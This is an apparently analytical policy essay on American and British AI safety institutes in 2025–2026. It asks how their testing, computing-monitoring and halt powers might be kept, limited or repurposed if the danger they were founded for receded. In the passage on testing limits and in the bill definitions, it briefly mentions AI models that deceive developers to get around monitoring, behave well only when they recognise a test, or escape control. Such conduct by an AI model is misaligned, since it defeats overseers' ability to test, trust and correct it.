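In June 2025, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and saw it as a sign of bipartisan support (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

For about a year the evidence mostly supported MacKenzie. The centre renegotiated its older testing agreements to match Lutnick's directives, although the government could have let them lapse if it had wanted to end the testing. The centre then signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered tests before and after a model's release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

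The centre also had broader support in Washington than Lutnick's language suggested. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, ten times its budget, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced his bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. This is less suspicious than an industry lobbying for its regulator's budget, because the centre cannot fine or block anyone, and a company may prefer one voluntary federal tester to many different state laws.

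The hopeful view became harder to defend in the second half of 2026. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

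Both outcomes are possible, and outsiders cannot tell which has happened without publication. Some technical work clearly continued, because in October Scale AI published a chemistry-risk test it had developed with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). But that test is a tool for others to use, and it does not show what the centre found when it examined an unreleased model.

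It is harder to argue that Britain abandoned its institute's mission than that the United States did. The British institute dropped a subject it had barely worked on, added one on crime, and kept its research on loss of control. Americans who worry about bias or loss of control have more reason to complain, because their government removed both from its centre's stated tasks and then let the centre become less active in public.

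### Loss of control returns to the British agenda

The British institute's main difficulty in 2026 came from the American government. The institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, so it relies on their goodwill. In September the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concluded that the institute could no longer rely on it.

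They proposed that the institute rely less on testing models before release, and suggested it could instead help British firms become trusted testers and study how to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. This resembles the polio charity's search for work that suited its skills, although the institute risked losing its access to models rather than the danger it was set up to address. They acknowledged that helping firms become testers went beyond the institute's current remit and would need a deliberate political decision. They also said it should refuse some work, such as leading the use of AI in public services, because technical staff were already its scarcest resource.

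Ministers soon gave it more work, though this was closer to its original purpose. On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript in the MP Liam Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

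The directors stood to gain from their warning, as George Tenet did when he warned about al-Qaeda, but the timing suggests they were not simply seeking money. The Treasury had announced the extra £120 million five weeks before the letter, and Byrne's committee had published many of the same concerns roughly two weeks before it. Burnham added that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those reports are good evidence that criminals and hostile states are misusing AI, but they provide little evidence about whether people could lose control of it. The companies' use of AI in their own research is more relevant to that risk.

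Burnham made human control of AI his main principle for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will publish proposals for international standards, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. The institute could take on this work quickly because it had kept its alignment and control researchers after 2025, when "safety" was out of fashion.

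The institute still depends on the companies' consent. In a speech that October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister recalled that Britain's early laws against child labour achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors (Narayan, 2026). The institute has the opposite problem, since it has more than a hundred experts but no law gives them access to the companies.

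## What would an AI safety body do if its founding threat receded?

In December 2026 this question is hypothetical, because few people who work on AI policy think the danger is receding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, some of them chief executives, asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Democrats have also turned to preventing the technology's worst harms (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

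Legislators are choosing the powers of AI safety bodies now, and a power is easier to limit before anyone holds it. MI5 apparently stopped working on serious crime about twenty years ago, but it still has the power to do so.

### Three ways the danger could recede

The danger would recede most completely if researchers showed that their methods for keeping AI under human control worked. Developers know their models best but want to sell them, so credible testing would have to come from outside teams that had full access and were rewarded for making the controls fail. Even these teams could only estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, so a model that carries out a million tasks a day might fail at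 1,000 of them.

That calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists among its "critical safety incidents" a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A model that could do this might also behave well whenever it recognised a test. Clean test results for one generation of models also would not show that the next generation is safe.

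Alternatively, the feared capability could prove less dangerous than expected. Biologists might find, for example, that AI gives an amateur little help in making a dangerous virus, because the laboratory work is the hard part. Specialists in that danger would be the best judges. They could compare how well people do with the model and with only a search engine, and repeat the trial for each new model. A few years without a disaster would be weaker evidence, because people could still argue, as they did after the Year 2000 computer problem, about whether the precautions had worked or the danger had been small.

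The danger could also change form. Suppose better methods let small groups train dangerous models on ordinary hardware. An office that watched giant data centres would then have little to do, although the public would be less safe. Scientists could describe the change, but the legislature should decide whether to extend the office's mandate to the new danger, as the German parliament did when it added to the BND's list of purposes. This is the easiest kind of change for a body in search of work to claim, since AI is likely to play some part in almost every kind of harm.

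The safety body would be badly placed to certify that the threat had receded. It would choose what to test, hold evidence that outsiders could not see, and have jobs at stake. Even officials who did not care about the budget would expect more blame for missing a catastrophe than for being too cautious.

As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that the danger persists, and that the body would report a continuing danger 95 percent of the time if there was one and 80 percent of the time if there was not. Its warning should then raise our estimate only from 50 to 54 percent. The same warning from an outside assessor that detected real dangers equally often, but gave a false alarm only 30 percent of the time when there was no danger, would raise it to 76 percent. If the body announced that the danger had passed, there would be an 80 percent chance that it was right. When a body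 has a motive to warn, its reassurances are generally better evidence than its warnings. Its warnings can still be true, as George Tenet's warnings about al-Qaeda were.

### Which powers could serve another purpose?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the most drastic powers. Their bill would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new cabinet-level agency would monitor advanced systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

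The three bills that Hashim and colleagues took most seriously would put a regulator in the Commerce Department instead. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government testers inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would rely on licensed private auditors and let the Commerce Secretary halt a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version.

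Celeste Wallander's distinction between general and specific assets helps to show which powers could most easily outlast the danger.

| Power | Example from 2026 | General or specific? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Government testers inside companies (SAFE) | Mostly general: the staff and their access could serve any test, though a test of knowledge about nerve agents serves only one purpose |
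| Monitoring large computing facilities | Monitoring of advanced AI at every stage (Ban Act) | General: police, tax and trade officials could all use a register of who owns and rents chips |
| Access to usage records | Auditors' access to any records they reasonably need (FRONTIER, July version) | Very general: the records could show what millions of people asked |
| Licensing | Approval before release (MONITOR) | General: officials could attach new conditions |
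| Orders to halt | Emergency orders against a named model (FRONTIER, July version) | Specific while the law demands proof of a catastrophic risk, and general without that test |

General assets helped NATO find useful work, but in a body with power over citizens and companies, the same flexibility is also a risk. Usage records are the clearest example. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General, the chief federal prosecutor, see the material behind an auditor's report on request, without limiting how prosecutors may use it. If an auditor copied customers' conversations to look for weapons research, prosecutors could therefore read them for other reasons.

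The same bill relies on developers to register themselves and assigns no one to monitor data centres. The closest American precedent for such monitoring is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report very large computing clusters and any training run (the computation that produces a model) that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden imposed this requirement without a vote in Congress, using a 1950 law for directing industry in the Korean War. President Trump ended it, also without a vote, by revoking the order.

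### Turning computing oversight to new uses

Suppose Congress creates an office to find dangerous training runs. Owners of large data centres must register with it, and companies that rent out computing power must identify any customer who uses more than 10²⁶ operations. A few years later, methods for controlling AI prove reliable. The office still has its register, inspectors and lawyers, but few dangerous training runs to find.

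Police then ask for help against a gang that runs automated fraud on rented chips. The office needs only a new priority to tell them which company probably holds the gang's records, and the police can get a court order for those records as they do now.

Finding such gangs by screening is much harder because they use so little computing power. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten thousand chips would reach the threshold in 116 days, but a gang with ten would need more than 300 years. The office would have to lower the threshold a long way to catch them. The July FRONTIER Act allows officials to raise the threshold but not lower it, so this would need a new law. If Congress had let the office set the number, a regulation would be enough.

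Foreign competition would be an easier new mission. The register already shows which foreign companies rent American chips, and the Commerce Department administers export controls. The American AI institute routinely compares foreign systems with American ones. The department has also stretched its powers before, when it had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

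Political speech has the strongest legal protection, but officials can get around that protection with informal pressure. They need no new power to test a public model's answers for political slant. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Punishing a company for its model's political answers would need a new law, which the courts would probably strike down under the First Amendment. An office that approves releases could get much the same result by delaying them, because a company waiting for approval has a strong reason to please the office. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach, so officials may be able to apply this kind of pressure without a statute too.

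| New use of the office | Does it need a new law? |
|---|---|
| Help police find who holds one suspect's records | No, only a new priority |
| Give police the whole register | It depends on whether the founding law limits sharing |
| Screen small users for signs of crime | Yes, if the law fixes the threshold |
| Track foreign customers | No, only a new priority |
| Test models for political slant | No, only a new priority |
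| Read users' conversations in bulk | Yes, and it would face a constitutional challenge |
| Hint that a friendlier model would get faster approval | No, although it would probably be unlawful |

Most of the intrusive steps need a new law, which provides some protection. But an office that has spent two years helping police with individual cases will have allies when it asks for police to be given access to the register.

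### Deadlines and end conditions

A sunset clause would close the body unless the legislature voted to keep it, but legislatures usually vote to renew. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act with 16 surveillance provisions set to expire in December 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after IRA bombs in Birmingham. It kept renewing or re-enacting the Act for a quarter of a century, then replaced it with a permanent law.

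Deadlines have had more effect in Texas, where a commission with its own staff reviews most state agencies about every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. In more than four decades and several hundred reviews, the state has abolished roughly forty agencies outright.

A renewal deadline can also close a body that the public still needs. Suppose a legislature votes for renewal 90 percent of the time, whatever the evidence. Over four deadlines, the chance of closure is 34 percent, whether or not the danger has passed. The deadline is useful only if the evidence affects the vote. The last temporary Patriot Act provisions lapsed in March 2020 without anyone having shown that terrorism was over, because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree.

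The July FRONTIER Act sets time limits on halt orders but not on the office that would advise on them. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days and a final one after at most 90. The Commerce Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on current facts. Congress receives a copy within three days. Whoever wants to keep the restriction therefore has to justify it again, and a similar rule could apply to the whole office every few years.

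An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan did include a time limit, but it would have applied only to the draft's three-year override of state AI laws, not to the federal regulator (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

A checkable end condition would tie a safety body's closure to evidence. Each halt order under the July bill must state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary must lift the order once they are met. Writing such a condition for a whole safety body is harder. Sanders and Casar would pause advanced development until their new agency had rules in place. A separate bill Sanders introduced in March would stop data centre construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate (2026)). Anyone can check whether the rules are in place or the law has passed, but neither would show that the danger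 has receded.

A better condition might be that outside teams fail to defeat the controls on three successive generations of models and that no critical safety incident occurs for five years. The body could still game this condition by inventing harder tests, and companies could game it by hiding incidents. The fourth generation might also fail in a new way. It would therefore be safer to cut the body's budget and suspend its powers when the condition is met than to close it immediately.

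### Outside judges, named purposes and old records

An outside assessment of the threat would reduce the problem of self-interest. The July FRONTIER Act already calls for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on whether the private auditors are independent of the AI industry. Congress could also ask it whether the regulator's founding threat still exists. The office would need access to secret test results and advice from people who understand them, many of whom work for the developers or the regulator. An outsider who saw only part of the evidence could also reassure Congress too soon. Congress would learn more from two assessors who had to explain their disagreements than from one.

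Stating what each power is for would have stopped several of the changes in the worked example. The July bill states this unusually thoroughly. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Federal officials, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent risk of this kind only through the bill's emergency orders.

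That clause would stop the Commerce Department from using an export law again to shut down a model on those grounds. But it covers only restrictions that rest in substantial part on imminent catastrophe. An official who gave trade policy as the reason could still use trade law. So the clause would protect developers less once officials' worry about catastrophe faded and they restricted models for other reasons.

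A fixed list of purposes can also leave out the next danger. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) made a similar complaint about a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would have overridden state laws without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. The July FRONTIER Act has a smaller version of this fault, because officials could not lower its threshold if better methods made a dangerous model possible with 10²⁵ operations.

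Deleting old data would rule out some misuse. The July bill sets minimum periods for keeping records, usually five years, but no maximum. Early deletion also has drawbacks. Investigators may need old logs to trace how an incident began, and the German constitutional court objected when officials destroyed surveillance records before the people concerned could learn of them. A sensible law might require companies and auditors to delete users' conversations within months but keep test methods and results for decades, because these would be useful if the danger returned and reveal little about anyone's private life.

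### Keeping a small reserve

A government could keep perhaps a tenth of the body's staff, along with its test methods, security clearances and contacts in other countries, instead of closing it. The body's stronger powers would stay in law, but using them would require a vote. NATO's revival after Russia invaded Ukraine suggests that keeping an institution after its founding threat recedes can be valuable.

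The value of a reserve depends on how much sooner it could be ready than a new body. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues called a very long wait given the pace of AI. Suppose a new body takes 18 months to become useful and a reserve takes six. The reserve would make a difference if the danger became serious between six and 18 months after the first warning. It would not help with a danger that came sooner, because it would not be ready, or later, because a government would have time to build a new body.

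A reserve also loses its skill unless it practises. People who tested models in 2027 might not know how to test those of 2032, so the reserve would need to examine some new models every year. It would then have a reason to report interesting findings and ask for more staff. A fixed cap on its size would limit this tendency but could also delay growth when the findings were alarming.

### Is abuse or weakness the likelier failure?

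In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could be used to justify a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that leaders who seize power have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do their work instead. They recommended making rules against such uses of AI and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems, so that no single group controlled them.

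Their argument applies to government generally, but it raises a particular worry about a safety body, which might see the strongest models before anyone else and use AI to do its own monitoring. The July FRONTIER Act does little about this because it excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's draft tried to guard against government abuse, at least where it could harm Anthropic. The Commerce Department would have needed a federal court order to block a model, and the court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have had to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. But as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out to Hashim, the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.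 Hashim called the draft the work of a company that had been the target of "a capricious executive branch".

Critics of the draft were more afraid that the regulator would be unable to regulate. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), who quoted him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company shows what it wants to ask for when it circulates a bill.

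An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, raises a similar objection. The Act's July text creates the post of Under Secretary for AI Security in its list of definitions and provides no money for the work apart from registration fees. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's power to make rules as narrow.

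An AI safety body could also come to serve the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. In June a leading AI developer published its own plan for federal regulation, centred on a stronger American AI institute. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the plan arrived while Washington was looking for its own approach. The developer may have been right to want a stronger institute, but a company that helps design its regulator can also decide what the regulator will not examine.

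At present, the institutes are more likely to be too weak than to abuse their powers, because they have almost none. But weakness does not rule out abuse. Officials without a proper statute improvise, and improvised powers have no stated purpose, renewal date or right of appeal. For example, the Commerce Department shut down two models with a law that Congress had written for exports, and the White House delayed British testers' access to new models by asking companies to withhold them. A carefully limited law could therefore reduce both risks, though a badly written one could increase them.

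How safety powers are used after the threat recedes also depends on which agency Congress gives them to. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous AI systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). That department also polices borders and enforces immigration law, so it would have more uses outside AI safety for information about who runs which systems than an office that only tests models would.

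### How AI differs from the Cold War case

Private companies build the systems that an AI safety body watches. Unlike the Soviet Union, they can lobby legislators and hire the body's analysts at several times their salary. They also have commercial reasons to understate or exaggerate the danger. A developer might announce that the danger has passed so that it can release a model sooner, while an established one might exaggerate the danger because expensive licences keep out smaller rivals. In the 1990s, suspicion fell mainly on agencies with budgets to defend, but AI companies' threat assessments deserve just as much suspicion.

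AI also changes much faster than armies do. Soviet forces took years to build, and analysts could count them in satellite images, whereas a new training method can spread in weeks. One danger might recede while another grew, which would make it hard to tell whether a safety body was changing its mission to address the new danger or to preserve itself. Congress would also have trouble keeping up, because a threshold that made sense when a bill was drafted could be far too high or too low by the time it took effect.

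AI may also make it much easier to redirect an agency. In the 1990s retraining took time, staff could object or leak, and, as Zegart found, even willing leaders struggled to change the FBI and the CIA. An office that used AI to read its records could change targets by giving the system new instructions. That would help it respond to a real new danger, but it would also remove the delay in which a parliament, a court or a journalist might notice misuse.

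The threat from AI may never clearly end. The Soviet Union ceased to exist on a known date, but methods for controlling AI are more likely to improve gradually, with some experts satisfied years before others and a few never satisfied. Governments may lose interest before the experts agree. The British and American institutes will turn five in November 2028, the age at which Carpenter and Lewis found American agencies most likely to close. The United States will also elect a new president that month.
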